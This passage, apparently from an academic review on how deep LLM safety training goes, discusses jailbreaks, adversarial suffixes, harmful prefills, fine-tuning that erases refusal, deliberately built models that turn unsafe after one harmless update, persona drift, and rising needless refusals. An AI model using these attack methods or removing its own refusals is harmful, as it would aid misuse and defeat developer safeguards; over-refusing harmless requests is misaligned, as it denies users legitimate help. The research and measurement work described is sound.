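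Making a model firmer in its decisions doesn't by itself make it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Human-written attacks still got harmful replies from Llama 41.5% of the time. The models also refused more harmless requests. On XSTest, the rate of these refusals rose from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen.

### Values in the first stage of training

All the training described so far came after the model had learned to predict text. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) instead introduced values during pretraining, while the model was still learning to do this. They inserted first-person comments, written by another model following a constitution, into about 10% of the documents. In each comment, which averaged 53 tokens, that other model judged the preceding text by the constitution's principles. Half of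 the annotated text was harmful and half was harmless.

One model was trained on the comments from the start of pretraining, another on the same comments only in the final stage of pretraining, and a third on them in both periods. Two comparison models were trained on none of the comments, and one of these also learned nothing from the harmful documents. All five then received the same further training on 300,000 conversations. This design isolates the effect of timing fairly well, although the late version also concentrated the comments in a shorter stretch of training.

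All three models with comments resisted jailbreak attacks better than the two without. Adding the comments late worked as well as adding them early, or better. On moral dilemmas that the training had never targeted, however, the two models with early comments chose the risky option less often and ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values. The model with late comments did no better than the models without comments and, like them, ranked learning and creativity highest.

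This is the most interesting of the training results for the question of depth. Late training was enough to produce resistance to attacks, which is a form of robustness to input changes, but it did not improve choices in unfamiliar dilemmas, which bear on whether a model acts on principle. A developer who measured only attack success rates would have missed the difference.

However, the experiment was small, and its largest models had three billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. The early version's advantage over the late one on risky choices grew from about 4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens to 19 points in the larger one, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Minder and colleagues also measured choices by the probabilities the models gave to two listed options, which may not match what a model would do when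 acting on its own. Finally, much of the benefit of the early comments disappeared when the later conversations didn't match the character in the comments.

### How few steps undo refusal

Undoing refusal takes far less effort than any of this. In the six-step experiment mentioned earlier, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned Llama-2-7B on 100 harmful examples. The share of harmful replies rose to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Each step used 64 examples, so the model saw each one about four times in total.

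The training signal was strongest at the first few tokens, where the model expected a refusal and the examples began to comply, and the model's predictions changed most there as well. This suggested a way to protect refusal. Qi and colleagues changed the fine-tuning so that a token has less influence the further the model has already moved on it. If $P$ is the model's current probability for a token in the training answer and $P_{\text{aligned}}$ the original model's, the usual gradient for that token is multiplied by

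$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + (P / P_{\text{aligned}})^{\beta_t}}$$

The weight starts at 1, when the two probabilities are equal. Once the token has become ten times as likely, the weight falls to about 0.02 if $\beta_t$ is 2, but only to 0.89 if $\beta_t$ is 0.1. Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all later ones, which nearly freezes the first five tokens and leaves the rest free to change.

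In a longer run of 25 passes through the harmful examples, ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful replies to 88.9%, while the constrained version raised it to 4.6%. The position of the constraint mattered. With a weak constraint on every token, the rate was 86.2%. A strong constraint on every token held it to 0.5% but made the model worse at learning other tasks. The model still learned to write database queries fairly well, but its accuracy on mathematics problems after training was 2.1%, compared with 37.4% when the constraint was strong only at the opening.

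The constrained runs also began with ten steps of smaller updates, and further tests separated the effects of the two changes. The table shows the share of harmful replies after fine-tuning Llama on three kinds of data, two of them harmless.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary | Smaller first steps only | Constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
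| Summaries of dialogues | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |

With the harmful examples, the constraint provides most of the protection. This is good evidence that refusal in this model depends heavily on the opening of the answer, because the model still refused even though training on the harmful answers could change everything after the fifth token. With the summaries, starting gently explains nearly all of the protection, and the constraint alone has almost no effect.

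Ten steps of ordinary fine-tuning on a harmless task, summarising dialogues, raised the rate of harmful replies to 22.1%. Qi and colleagues suspect that the aligned model gave high probability to openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the summaries in the training data started straight away. Correcting this mismatch required large updates to the model's predictions for the first few tokens, which may have disrupted its refusals too.

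### Does recovery training also resist retraining?

Qi and colleagues gave their recovery-trained model the same fine-tuning. This is the only experiment described here that compares resistance to prompts with resistance to retraining in a single pair of models.

| Fine-tuning data | Original aligned model | Recovery-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Examples of an absolutely obedient assistant | 79.5% | 53.9% |
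| Summaries of dialogues | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |

Recovery training increased both kinds of resistance, but by very different amounts. It nearly eliminated successful prefills and prevented most of the accidental damage from fine-tuning on harmless data. But after fine-tuning on harmful examples, the model still gave harmful replies more than half the time. Adding the constraint reduced that rate to 5.2%, no better than with the constraint on the original model.

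The earlier example of a ten-token harmful answer suggests why. Model B has an even chance of stopping at each token, so if someone supplies the first token, it still has nine chances to stop. A harmful training example contains all ten tokens, and fine-tuning on it makes the model more likely to continue at every one. Spreading refusal along the reply therefore defends well against someone who can force only the beginning, but much less well against someone who can train on the whole answer.

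### Failure after one harmless step

A model can also have one kind of resistance and none of the other. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that a model can behave perfectly on every possible input and still fail after a single update on harmless data.

The proof works because different parameters can compute the same function. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$. With $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, it returns its input unchanged. With $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0.1$, it does the same, so comparing inputs and outputs can't distinguish the two networks. If both are then updated once on the input 1, with a training signal toward a slightly smaller output, each parameter changes in proportion to the other. If the step size times the signal is 0.01, the first network's parameters both become 0.99, and its output falls from 1 to 0.98.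 In the second network, $w_2$ falls by 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, to zero, so the output also falls to zero.

Bakman and colleagues apply the same idea to larger networks. They insert an invertible matrix $A$ between two layers and its inverse after it, so that

$$W_2 A^{-1} A W_1 x = W_2 W_1 x$$

$A$ leaves the network's outputs the same but changes how the network responds to training. For almost any forbidden output and any update data, one can choose $A$ so that a single training step on that data makes the network produce that output. The number of forbidden outputs one can hide in a network this way grows with its number of parameters.

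This proves that such networks exist, not that ordinary training produces them. The study's definition of robustness is also strict, since a model must stay aligned after one step of any size, however large. To show that the problem can occur in real language models, the researchers built some on purpose, by minimising

$$L(\theta;\, \text{safe replies}) + L(\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta;\, \text{harmless data});\, \text{unsafe replies})$$

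The first term keeps the current model $\theta$ behaving well. The second rewards bad behaviour in the model that would result from one training step of size $\eta$ on unrelated harmless data. The finished models passed standard behavioural tests of privacy, safety and honesty, then failed after that one step. Qi and colleagues saw much milder damage from ordinary summaries, in a model that nobody had trained to be fragile.

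The theorem implies that prompting and prefilling cannot measure persistence. Two models with identical outputs have the same token depth, are equally robust to input changes, and make the same choices in every new case, yet one may keep its refusals through further training while the other loses them at once. To measure persistence, researchers have to update the model or examine its parameters.

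A good result on a test before release applies only to the exact parameters tested, so a company that keeps updating a model needs to test it again after each update. Someone who downloads an open model and fine-tunes it on customer emails can't rely on the developer's results either, even if the emails are harmless and the developer tested thoroughly.

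## Whether fragility shows that values are shallow

Few people who doubt that language models have values appeal to anything as technical as Bakman and colleagues' theorem. They point to jailbreaks, which are texts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Their argument is short:

1. Text alone can put any current language model into an unaligned mode.
2. If text alone can put a system into an unaligned mode, the system has not internalised its values.
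3. So current language models have not internalised their values.

The experiments support the first premise well if it means that text can get a model to break a rule. But "unaligned mode" suggests that the model has lost all its values, and most experiments recorded only a single harmful reply. A model that writes a harmful reply under an adversarial suffix may still be polite and eager to help, as its developers also trained it to be.

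Whether the second premise is true depends on what "internalised" means. If a system has internalised a value only when no text could ever make it act otherwise, the premise is true by definition. Hardly anyone would pass that test, since threats, lies and clever arguments are also just words. Developers wouldn't want such a model, because it might also ignore their corrections. If "internalised" means that the system acts on the value very reliably, the premise is false, because a very reliable system can still fail on rare inputs.

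The looser meaning is closer to how many philosophers think about desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a philosophical study of whether AI systems can have mental states, describes the view that desiring something means having a suitable set of dispositions across many actual and possible circumstances. A set of dispositions can be suitable even if it has exceptions.

A more modest version of the argument still holds. If ordinary, easy-to-find changes to the input often make a system act against a value, the system holds that value weakly at best. This applies to Vicuna, whose refusals disappeared after one stray space. It applies less well where an attacker needs a long search to find a change that works.

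Another reply is that the argument applies to only part of an agent. A language model predicts text, and its predictions are like a person's first associations, before any judgement or self-control. Plenty of those are nasty, but that doesn't mean the person has no values. On this view, developers can build the rest of the agent around the model, including a monitor that intervenes when something goes wrong. A model that describes human values well could supply the monitor's standards, even if a clever prompt could make the model's own output violate them.

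The success of Zhang and colleagues' probe suggests that such a monitor can work. But anyone who gives this reply accepts the conclusion for the model on its own and relies on a larger system instead. If the monitor is another language model that reads the attacker's text, it may have the same weakness.

### The rule or a narrow substitute?

A related argument is that training taught models a narrow substitute for the rule against helping people cause serious harm, one that agrees with the rule on the training examples and departs from it elsewhere. The rule is simple, it appears throughout ordinary text, and developers have reinforced it for years. Someone who understood it would recognise a request for a nerve agent in any language, in the past tense or inside a data file. Models have complied with requests disguised in these ways, although they can usually say that the same request is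 harmful when asked directly. People mostly use this argument against the hope that capable models will pick up human values by default.

The argument depends on the model recognising the harm in the disguised request, and Mishra and colleagues found that this recognition is often weak. The substitute may also be broader than the argument implies, because in one of the training experiments described earlier, preference training reduced harmful replies about as much for rare kinds of harm as for common ones. Forced openings also work on base models, so they can succeed without a badly learned rule.

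Some jailbreaks also resemble deception. A hospital clerk who gives a patient's records to a caller posing as a doctor still cares about privacy. A model may likewise believe a false story in which helping would be right. The success of such stories may even be evidence that the model responds to moral reasons, since the stories work by supplying them.

This defence can't cover gibberish, which tells no story. It also has trouble explaining why a model continues a harmful answer after its refusal signal returns, since a clerk who saw through a caller partway through would normally hang up. For role-play attacks and reworded requests, Chua and colleagues found that both the harm signal and the refusal signal came back while the model was writing the harmful answer. They think the refusal signal came too late to change the course set by the prompt.

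### Conflicting norms

The philosopher Raphaël Millière (2025) gives a more specific diagnosis in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these norms can conflict. For example, a student practising for a debate might ask the model to defend a hateful position.

People face such conflicts too. In an example from the philosopher W. D. Ross, someone has to break a promise to prevent a serious accident. Both duties matter, but the person can weigh them and conclude that preventing the accident is more important. According to Millière, preference training doesn't give a model this ability. It strengthens tendencies to answer certain kinds of prompts in certain ways, and when two of them conflict, the wording of the prompt determines which one the model follows. A model that has learned to refuse requests about building bombs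 will also refuse similar ones about missiles, but it may not refuse a request in which helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in an unfamiliar way.

One objection is that models simply fail to recognize that far-fetched stories are false. Millière replies that the conflict would remain even if the student in the debate example were telling the truth. He adds that models can usually identify a story as implausible when asked.

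His diagnosis doesn't explain all the fragility, since a stray space doesn't set one norm against another. He sets aside meaningless strings because a separate classifier can catch them, which may be good enough for safety but doesn't explain why the strings work. He also underestimates how far training can generalise. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on conversations about users' own dilemmas reduced misbehaviour in very different situations.

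Firm values may not require deliberation. A decent person asked to help poison someone refuses without weighing anything. Being able to reason one's way to exceptions can also be a weakness, because a clever attacker can supply the reasons.

### Does reasoning help?

If models lack only the ability to deliberate, those that reason at length before answering should resist attacks better. Millière tried several attacks on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025. The model sometimes mentioned safety concerns in its reasoning but gave the harmful answer anyway. He also notes that OpenAI's o1 failed against 28% of the strongest attacks on one benchmark, although it did better than the older GPT-4o. However, a handful of transcripts and one benchmark are weak evidence.

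Ri, Panigrahi and Arora ran a much larger test on four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters (*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, 2026). They trained a linear probe on the model's internal activity at the first token of its reasoning. The probe scored a request the model went on to refuse higher than one it went on to answer 84% to 95% of the time. A classifier given only that first token did little better than chance.

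An early signal doesn't prove that the reasoning is useless, because some requests are so clear that they need no thought. The researchers therefore cut the reasoning short at various points and had the model write eight answers from each. If a share $q$ of the answers are refusals, then

$$4q(1-q)$$

measures how open the outcome still is. It is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. After only a fifth of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2, roughly the value for a split of 95 to 5.

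Turning the reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of requests, and no model improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three models tended to comply more, while gpt-oss-20b tended to refuse more. In 15% to 34% of the reasoning texts, the model swung between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance, but 71% to 92% of these swings had no significant effect on the answer.

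Training the models to reason about safety mostly made them more cautious in general. In the clearest case, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on its own safety reasoning reduced its compliance with harmful requests from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised its needless refusals from 6.0% to 44.6%.

These results support Millière on one important point, that training a model to reason doesn't automatically make it weigh conflicting norms. But they don't show that the models never weigh anything, because a model may reach a sensible judgement while it reads the request, and a probe can't distinguish that from a reflex. Ri and colleagues also found that when a swing did affect the answer, it went in the direction the text implied at least 87% of the time, so the reasoning occasionally works as it should. They didn't test any very large models.

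Other evidence suggests that the early part of the reasoning matters most. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) cites studies in which reasoning training made vision-language models easier to jailbreak. Adjusting the early reasoning steps restored their safety without making them worse at reasoning. If such a small change can restore safety, reasoning training probably hadn't erased it.

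### Hidden or absent?

Philosophers call a disposition "masked" when something still has it but can't show it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a well-known example. A glass wrapped in packing material won't break when struck, yet it seems as fragile as ever. This is a counterexample to the obvious definition, that a glass is disposed to break when struck if striking it would break it.

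A thing can also behave as if it had a disposition it lacks. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it would break when struck if someone who hates styrofoam heard the sound and tore it apart. Philosophers say the dish mimics fragility. In the same way, a base model that continues a refusal after someone forces its response to begin with "I apologize" mimics a disposition to refuse.

An adversarial suffix seems to stop a model from refusing without removing its disposition to refuse, much as packing material stops a glass from breaking without making it less fragile. The model refuses again when the suffix is removed. Ben-Tov and colleagues also made most attacks fail with the suffix still in place, by blocking its influence on a few template tokens.

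The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosophers Choi and Gundersen deny that the wrapped glass is disposed to break when struck. They say it is disposed to break when struck without packing. By the same reasoning, the model is disposed to refuse only when there is no suffix.

Handfield and Bird raise a stronger objection in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*. They argue that we can't credit someone with a masked disposition to follow a rule when some of the dispositions masking it are fairly permanent and part of the person. Packing material is separate from the glass, but a model's tendency to continue a text as it began is part of the model, and a forced opening only triggers it. This point is also disputed. Ashwell (2010), in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, argues that anyone who accepts masks should accept that they can be internal.

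Both sides can agree on what the model will do with every input, so their dispute is partly about what to call that behaviour. Calling a disposition "masked" is useful only if there is some way to test whether it is there. Just as one can remove the packing from a glass, one can block whatever interferes with a model's refusal and see whether refusal returns, then repeat the test on a base model as a check. When Kwon did this with forced openings, the aligned model moved towards refusal much more than the base model did. That is reasonable evidence of a masked disposition, although most replies still weren't refusals.

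### Short strings and rare strings

The philosophers Manley and Wasserman define dispositions in a way that allows for degrees, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An object is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the cases in which something strikes it. They imagine a sturdy concrete block that nobody would call fragile, because it shatters only if it lands on one corner at exactly the right angle.

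An adversarial suffix may be a blow of this kind. It looks like a tiny change because it is only about twenty tokens long, but its length doesn't show how special it is. The 2023 search went through 500 rounds of 512 candidates, or 256,000 strings. If it had picked them at random, the best would be roughly a one-in-256,000 string. Information theory counts every halving of the possibilities as one bit, so that is

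$$\log_2 256{,}000 \approx 18 \text{ bits}$$

of selection, slightly less than it takes to pick out a password of four random letters. The real search isn't random, since it uses the model's parameters to choose promising tokens and builds on the results of each round. The string it finds could therefore be much rarer than 18 bits suggests. Random strings of the same length left Qwen's refusal signal strong in Arditi and colleagues' test.

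Strings of a rare kind can still be very numerous. If a model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $2^{300}$ possible strings of twenty tokens. If only one in $2^{100}$ worked, there would still be about $2^{200}$ working strings, far too many for any developer to block one at a time.

The proportion of cases also depends on how one counts them, a problem the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises for the definition in general. A model might refuse with nearly every possible suffix and still fail to refuse with most of the suffixes attackers send. The failure rate on attackers' suffixes matters more for safety, because an attacker needs only one that works and can share it. But it would be odd to judge whether the model has a disposition to refuse by counting only suffixes that a search selected because they make it fail.

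Small changes that nobody had to search for are therefore better evidence of shallow values. Lin, Brown and colleagues found the stray space by accident, and anyone could think of starting a reply with "Sure".

### How people compare

Millière thinks people are much harder to manipulate than models because people can stop and deliberate. He grants that they often fail to, especially under stress or time pressure, and that con artists exploit this. For example, an attacker might pose as a colleague who needs access to files before a deadline, so that the target's duty to help conflicts with the duty to protect information.

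Wording affects human choices as well. In a 1981 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the certain option was described as saving 200 lives, 72% chose it over a gamble. When the same option was described as letting 400 people die, 22% chose it.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five models for a similar effect. The researchers asked each model which of two moral violations was worse, such as a betrayal or an act of cruelty, and then asked again with the order reversed. In 26 of 30 sets of comparisons, the order alone changed how the model ranked the moral principles or whether its choices formed a consistent ranking. When the researchers averaged the results over all the sets, four of the five models seemed to have a stable ranking, but for three of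 those four it matched none of the rankings from individual sets. The researchers note that people's moral choices show similar reversals. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so the results may exaggerate their instability.

Philosophers have long argued about whether such findings undermine the idea of human character. In *Lack of Character* (2002), John Doris used experiments in social psychology to argue that people don't have broad traits such as compassion, only narrow ones tied to particular situations. In one experiment, 14 of 16 people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with 1 of 25 who hadn't found one. If finding a dime can affect whether someone helps a stranger, it is less strange that a stray space can change a model's behaviour.

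But when other psychologists repeated the dime experiment in the 1970s, they found no such effect. Milgram's experiments, in which most people obeyed orders to give a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks, have held up better, but an experimenter who keeps insisting is not a small change. The evidence that trivial details can reverse people's behavior is therefore weaker than it once seemed, and does little to excuse fragility in models.

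People also have an advantage unrelated to their values, because nobody can reset them. A suffix search tries thousands of strings on a model that has no memory of the previous ones, whereas a person would become suspicious after a few. Nobody knows what such a search would find if it could be run on a person.

### Values that belong to a character

Another possibility is that values belong to the characters a language model can play rather than to the model itself. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare the model to an author. It learns to write many characters in pretraining, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users normally talk to. On this view, some attacks leave the Assistant's values intact but switch the model to a different character.

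One surprising piece of their evidence is that models trained to write insecure code without telling the user later expressed a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This didn't happen when the requests in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code. The code was much the same in both cases, but it suggested a malicious author only in the first.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for these characters in the internal activity of three open models. The researchers had each model play up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its average activity in each. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the default Assistant. A base model showed nearly the same pattern, so training seems to have selected a character type that already existed. The paper concludes that training "only loosely tethers" models to this character.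 In a long conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the Assistant and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

Keeping the model's activity within its normal range on this axis prevented that. It also cut the share of harmful replies from 83% to 41% in Qwen3 32B and from 65% to 33% in Llama, according to *Large Language Models Can Drift from Helpful Personas to Harmful Ones*, a summary of the study by the education company DeepLearning.AI. This suggests that drifting away from the Assistant is a large part of the problem, but probably not all of it, since about half the harmful replies remained.

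Marks and colleagues acknowledge that gibberish is hard for this theory to explain, because they doubt that a model would expect the Assistant to become more compliant on seeing a meaningless string. Their explanation is that the string exploits a flaw in the model that disrupts its portrayal of the Assistant, much as getting an author drunk could change how a character behaves. This may be right, but the theory is hard to refute if any behaviour that doesn't fit it can be attributed to a flaw.

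The theory also gives users limited reassurance, because they depend on the whole system. Developers have to give the Assistant good values and also make sure that the Assistant is the character answering. Attacks that change the character are evidence of failure at the second task and weaker evidence about the first.

### Three hypotheses

These arguments suggest three hypotheses about what safety training does:

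- **A thin gate.** Training adds a mechanism that starts a refusal and leaves the rest of the model much as it was.
- **A value that misfires.** Training gives the model a real value, but the model doesn't reliably recognise when it applies.
- **A favoured character.** The model can play many characters, and training makes one with good values the default.

All three hypotheses allow attacks to succeed, so we can't tell which is right from success rates alone. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a critique of behavioural testing based on Aristotle's view of character, argues more generally that a sample of a system's behaviour is compatible with more than one set of underlying dispositions. But the hypotheses predict different things about what happens inside the model during an attack and how it behaves afterwards.

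| Hypothesis | With an adversarial suffix | With a harmful prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Thin gate | The refusal signal falls, the harm signal stays, and the model answers much as a base model would | The model detects the harm but continues much as a base model would |
| Value that misfires | The harm signal falls, or doesn't reach the tokens where the model settles on a reply | The model turns back once it detects the harm |
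| Favoured character | Activity moves away from the Assistant, and other traits change along with refusal | The model continues as a character who knows the request is harmful and helps anyway |

The thin gate is the simplest explanation of the suffix results, because a suffix suppresses the refusal signal while the model still seems to represent the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues also report that fine-tuning a model until it stops refusing hardly changes its internal judgement of what is harmful, which suggests that refusal can be removed without removing that judgement.

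If refusal were only a gate, however, some models would comply more often than they do. Llama-2 often wrote something harmless even after a 40-token prefill, and with its usual system prompt it resisted most harmful requests even when its refusal direction was removed. Qwen 7B didn't, so the idea of a thin gate may describe one model well and another badly.

The simplest version of the misfiring-value explanation explains prefills poorly, because the probes found strong harm signals in models that went on complying. It explains disguised requests better, since the harm signal there is often weak. It can be extended to suffixes using Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that a suffix crowds out the request at the template tokens just before the reply. The model would then have registered the harm in one place and failed to use it in another. But a value that acts only through a few tokens is hard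 to distinguish from a gate that opens and closes according to the harm signal. The two would differ only when refusal fails, because a model with a real value should still show it in other ways, such as adding warnings, leaving out the most dangerous steps or stopping later on.

The favoured-character theory fits Chua and colleagues' role-play results best, because a character who knows what is wrong and doesn't care would show a strong harm signal and a weak refusal signal. The theory isn't needed to explain prefills, which also work on base models that have no trained Assistant to displace. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with template markers is harder to explain. Under the theory, the model should be well into playing a harmful character after 500 tokens of a harmful answer, yet a few markers made it refuse again. The theory is still consistent with this result if the markers made the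 harmful text look like part of the user's message rather than something the Assistant had written.

For gibberish suffixes, the character theory and the thin-gate theory make different predictions, which researchers could check with existing tools. If a suffix replaces the Assistant, the model's activity should move along Lu and colleagues' axis, and its tone and its answers to unrelated moral questions should change too. If the suffix only disables a gate, the model should still sound like the same assistant and hold the same opinions on everything else while it helps with the burglary.

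## How depth could be measured

Choosing between these hypotheses for a particular model requires separate measurements for each of the five meanings of "deep." The measures below use refusal as their example because most published tests study it. Qi and colleagues used prefills, suffix searches and fine-tuning to test three of the five meanings in a single model, but no study described here has tested all five.

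### Token depth

The KL profile, which Qi and colleagues plotted for Llama and Gemma, averages the divergence between the aligned model $P$ and the base model $Q$ at each position $k$ over $N$ harmful requests $x_i$ with harmful answers $y_i$:

$$D(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x_i, y_{i,<k}) \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid x_i, y_{i,<k})\big)$$

This requires the weights of both models. The profile reflects every kind of change, so it helps to plot one for general data as well, as Sun and colleagues did.

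The recovery curve comes closer to what most people want to know. Let $R(k)$ be the share of requests for which the model adds nothing harmful after someone has forced the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer. The effect of training is then

$$R_{\text{aligned}}(k) - R_{\text{base}}(k)$$

Anyone who can prefill both models can measure this. Subtracting the base model's rate accounts for harmful answers that trail off even without safety training. A low result can still mislead, because a strong habit of continuing text may hide a disposition to refuse, as Kwon's tests suggested.

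Young defines a stricter standard. A model is recoverable at depth $T$ if, after almost any harmful opening from a chosen collection, it gives recovery tokens such as "Sorry" a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ at every position up to $T$. Even a small $\varepsilon$ can make a recovery token likely. With a 5% chance at each of 50 positions, the model will write at least one 92% of the time. But a recovery token may not lead to a refusal, so judging the whole continuation is safer.

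### Input margin

For robustness to input changes, the natural measure is the cost of the cheapest perturbation $\delta$ that makes the model comply at least half the time:

$$m(x) = \min\{\,c(\delta) : P(\text{comply} \mid x, \delta) \ge 0.5\,\}$$

Choosing $c$ is difficult for text. A practical choice is search effort, measured by the number of candidate strings a standard search tries before the model's response flips on half the requests. Searches like the one from 2023 need the model's weights, while those that use a second model to reword the request need only the first model's replies. Both kinds give an upper limit, because a better search might need fewer candidates.

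Researchers should also try random strings of the same length, to separate the effect of the search from the effect of adding any text. If none of $n$ random strings works, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than $3/n$ of all such strings would. After ten thousand failures, up to 0.03% of strings could still work, and a search could easily find one.

Tests that change the format need a control too. Earlier studies removed the chat template, which also removed the signs that an assistant was about to answer. Minder and colleagues instead replace the template with five short exchanges between a user and an assistant about neutral facts. This keeps the roles clear, so a change in behaviour is better evidence that the model's refusals depend on the format.

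A model's probabilities can show that it is close to changing its response before it does. Suppose one model refuses a request with probability 0.9 and another with 0.999. If the software always picks the likeliest reply, both refuse every time, but the log-odds of refusal are 2.2 for the first and 6.9 for the second. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) tested a similar idea on multiple-choice questions. Three quantities together predicted which rewordings would turn a right answer into a wrong one: the correct answer's lead on the original question, how far the rewording moved the model's internal activity, and how much the model amplified that shift. The relationship also held for kinds of rewording that were not used to fit the prediction. It is unknown whether it holds for refusals.

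*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) found that internal and external measures of robustness can disagree about the same perturbation, and that neither of two model families was consistently more robust. A misspelling can also change how a word splits into tokens, so a position-by-position comparison of internal activity partly measures token misalignment.

### Internal spread

Spread is the size of the smallest set of components $S$ whose removal stops refusal without damaging the model's other abilities:

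$$s = \min\{\,|S| : \text{refusal}_{-S} \le \tau \ \text{ and } \ \text{ability}_{-S} \ge 0.95 \times \text{ability}\,\}$$

The subscript $-S$ means "with $S$ removed", and $\tau$ is a refusal rate fixed in advance, such as 10%. Without the condition on ability, a researcher could stop the model from refusing by breaking it.

To remove one direction, Minder and colleagues compute candidates at layers between 50% and 85% of the way through the model. They choose the candidate with the highest product of two scores, the rate of successful jailbreaks and the coherence of answers to harmless requests. They then remove it from the weights and rerun all their tests. Researchers could measure spread by repeating this on the edited model until refusal fell below $\tau$, and removing the same number of random directions from another copy as a control.

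All this requires access to the model's weights. The count is again an upper limit, because nobody can try every possible set. Counts of different things also aren't comparable. For example, one direction runs through the whole network, while one attention head is a small part of a single layer.

Some studies assume that a model's refusals depend on a single direction. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) removed one refusal direction from each of four large models and used the results as substitutes for versions without safety training. If refusal in one of those models also depends on something else, the modified version is still partly safety-trained.

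Measuring where training changed a model's internal activity is easier, but it doesn't show which changes matter. *MENTIS* (2026) compared four pairs of models before and after preference training and found that safe prompts sometimes produced larger internal shifts than unsafe ones. The paper acknowledges that researchers would have to intervene on the affected layers to learn what the shifts do.

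### Persistence

To measure persistence, one trains the model against the behaviour and counts the examples or steps until it is mostly gone. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a suitable score, the probability that a judge $J$ approves a reply $y$ from the model with parameters $\theta$:

$$S_J(\theta) = P\big(J(x, y) = 1\big)$$

It stresses that alignment is not a single criterion, so every score should come with its judge. Persistence can then be the number of training examples that halves the score:

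$$n_{1/2} = \min\{\,n : S_J(\theta_n) \le \tfrac{1}{2} S_J(\theta_0)\,\}$$

The number means little without the training data, learning rate and batch size. Qi and colleagues' results with harmless summaries show that the choice of data can matter in unexpected ways. A useful control would be to train a neutral habit into the same model, such as ending every reply with a certain phrase, and count the examples needed to remove it. If the habit and the value disappear after the same number of examples, the weakness isn't specific to values.

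Another option is to fix the amount of harmful training and measure the damage. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a 2026 OpenAI study, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution in realistic conversations, then fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice. Its average score on two health tests fell by 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, not much less than the 0.33 drop for a comparison model. On three broader tests of alignment, its score fell by only 0.10, compared with 0.36. The harmful training made its medical advice worse without changing its behavior much elsewhere. But Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that the comparison model had skipped this stage of reinforcement learning, so a long stage of any kind might have had the same effect.

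### Principle or surface pattern

The Deep Value Benchmark, which Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, has the clearest design for telling a principle from a surface pattern. In one of its cases, a user is choosing between AI legal assistants. The user always prefers an assistant that avoids harm and gives frequent updates to one that corrects past errors and gives few updates. The model then has to predict the user's choice between an assistant that avoids harm but gives few updates and one that corrects errors and gives frequent updates. The score is the share of $K$ test questions on which the model picks the option with the user's value:

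$$\text{DVGR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[\text{prediction}_i \text{ follows the value}]$$

The Deep Value Generalization Rate (DVGR) is 1 for a model that always follows the value, 0 for one that always follows the surface feature, and 0.5 for one that guesses.

The 11 values include duties such as keeping faith with others and repairing past wrongs, and broad social values such as security and tradition. GPT-4o suggested a list of surface features, and human raters picked the 20 that seemed most neutral and widely applicable. Ashkinaze and colleagues combined the values and features into 400 cases across eight fields, from commerce to healthcare. They showed each model 5, 20 or 40 of the user's choices and asked ten test questions per case at each of these three levels, for 12,000 questions per model. On a sample of 1,302 questions, they also asked the model to reason first,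 or told it to follow the user's underlying values and not shallow preferences.

| Model | Standard prompt | Reasoning first | Told to follow values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 37% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 30% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 21% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 21% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 20% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 23% | 28% |
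| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 23% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 30% | 36% |

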